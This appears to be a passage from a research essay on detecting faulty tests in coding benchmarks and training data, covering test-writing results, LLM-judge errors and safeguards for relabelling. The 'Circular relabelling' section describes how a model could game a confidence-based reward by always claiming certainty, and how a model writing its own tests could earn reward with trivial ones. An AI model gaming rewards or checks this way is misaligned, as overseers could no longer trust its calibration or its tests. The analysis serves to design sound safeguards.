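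Models are not yet good at writing such tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches. A suite succeeded on a task if it met three conditions:

- It failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch.
- It accepted every correct patch.
- It rejected every wrong patch.

The best agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, met all three conditions on only 9.21% of the tasks. It met the first, treating the gold patch correctly, on 59.29%, so about one in six of those suites also judged all the other patches correctly. On average, its tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted just 50.20% of the correct ones. If a developer used them to check a model's confident failures, these tests would reject many good patches a second time.

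The standard is hard to meet because a typical task has more than 100 patches and a single mistake means failure. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks whose tests were easy to write. They labelled patches as correct or wrong by running the official tests. They first removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but some faults remain. In a task for the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of addresses, while the agent's tests ignore it. The agent's tests also require an error for an empty setting, but the official tests don't. The issue mentions neither requirement. Some of the agents' apparent errors could therefore be errors in the official tests.

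Test writing improves with training. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of test writing, choosing those whose tests best separated good patches from bad ones. Its success rate rose from 1.29% to 3.88%, and it also fixed more bugs on three benchmarks.

### Checking tests by running them

Rajan tried to repair tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, and found that many of the repairs were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to reject particular wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. In a smaller group of faulty tests that Rajan examined, one passed the same argument to a function twice, and another expected Django's `escape()` to decode HTML characters, which it is meant to encode. In a training set, either test would reject every correct patch.

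A model acting as judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It judged whether each new test would block the wrong patch it was written for. Over four runs, it gave 92 yes verdicts, and execution could check 61 of them. Of those, 31 were right, 14 were wrong because the test failed on the gold patch, and 16 were wrong because the test passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one. When Rajan first discarded tests that failed on the gold patch, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without that filter, the judge marked seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

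Running the tests also exposed two mistakes in Rajan's own software. In one, a later run had overwritten a results file, so most of the repair runs targeted the wrong patches. In the other, the software applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code and then ran the tests anyway. Neither mistake produced an error message, so a developer who relied on the judge's opinions might never have noticed them.

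These figures come from one older model and 11 tasks, and later results are much better. For 290 of 324 suspected wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data, Rajan now has a test that the gold patch passes and the suspected fix fails. Running the tests can confirm that the two patches behave differently, but only models judged the 324 fixes to be wrong.

### Circular relabelling

Trusting a confident model without proof that the test is bad rewards the model for claiming certainty about everything. Suppose a developer changes a failure to a pass whenever the model stated at least 90%. For a patch with a 45% chance of passing, the honest estimate earns an average Brier reward of 0.7525, but stating 100% always earns 1, because the patch either passes or has its label changed. With the added point for success, even an empty patch can earn the maximum reward.

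The developer might not notice, since every patch the model rated at 100% would count as a pass and the model's calibration would look perfect. The same problem would arise if the developer changed passes to failures whenever the model stated 10% or less, because the model could then earn the full Brier reward by always stating zero.

Discarding confident failures has a similar effect. The remaining patches rated at 90% or more would all be passes, so the model would never lose reward for being too confident. Northcutt and colleagues warn that repeated relabelling can go wrong, and they remove suspect examples instead. Removing examples is safer when a separate model picks them once, before training, but it is not safe when the model being trained can affect the choice through its stated confidence.

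A related problem arises when one model writes both code and tests. If a test is rewarded whenever programs pass it, the model can get the most reward by writing trivial tests that every program passes, as Nunez and Najafirad (2026) note in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*. They reward a test only if programs that do well on a separate set of given tests also tend to pass it. A model's assessment of its own work needs a similar outside reference, though the given tests can contain errors too.

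Even accurate corrections can introduce a bias if they all go in one direction. In the earlier audit example, about 500 of the 1,000 patches were correct and 450 passed. If reviewers look only at confident failures and rightly change 80 of them to passes, there are now 530 passes. A model trained on the original labels would be 5 points underconfident on average, while one trained on the corrected labels would be 3 points overconfident.

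### Safeguards

Reviewers should check a random sample of cases where the model and the tests agree, as well as the disagreements. A bug that both the model and the tests miss looks like a confident success, so ranking cases by disagreement won't find it. A random audit that can estimate the tests' error rates would also find some of these bugs.

A person or a model from another developer should rule on the labels, not the model being trained on them, and the reviewer should not see that model's stated confidence. Rajan hid earlier verdicts from later reviewers, and a third reviewer agreed with the first on 90% of a sample of 40 cases. But all the reviewers were Claude models, so they could have made the same mistakes.

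The developer should run the tests to settle whatever execution can settle, including whether a new test passes on the gold patch and fails on the patch it targets. A test that doesn't run properly shouldn't count as evidence for either side. Execution alone can't settle whether a test is over-strict, so the developer can leave the task unscored until someone has judged it.

Finally, the developer should correct the test or the issue and regrade every attempt at the task, including those the model doubted, so that the new labels depend on what the patches do and not on what the model said about them. Changing only the labels of confident attempts would make the reward circular again.

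### A way to test the idea

SWE-Gym would be a good dataset for testing whether confidence helps, because Zhang and colleagues have already judged 2,001 of its tasks. Researchers could train a model to state calibrated probabilities on other tasks, rank the SWE-Gym tasks by disagreement, and see how many flawed ones appear near the top.

Ranking tasks by the model's confidence would be useful only if it found bad tests more reliably than picking at random from the tasks the model never solved. In the pool from which Zhang and colleagues drew their training set, 71% of those tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. The ranking would have to separate these tasks from the other 29%, which are merely hard.

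Confident disagreement could help more with finding false passes, because pass rates give little indication of where they are. But models' judgment has also looked weakest on false passes. DeepSeek and MiMo were only slightly better than chance at recognising their own on MBPP, and reviewers who used such weak doubts to rank cases would still have to do most of the searching themselves.
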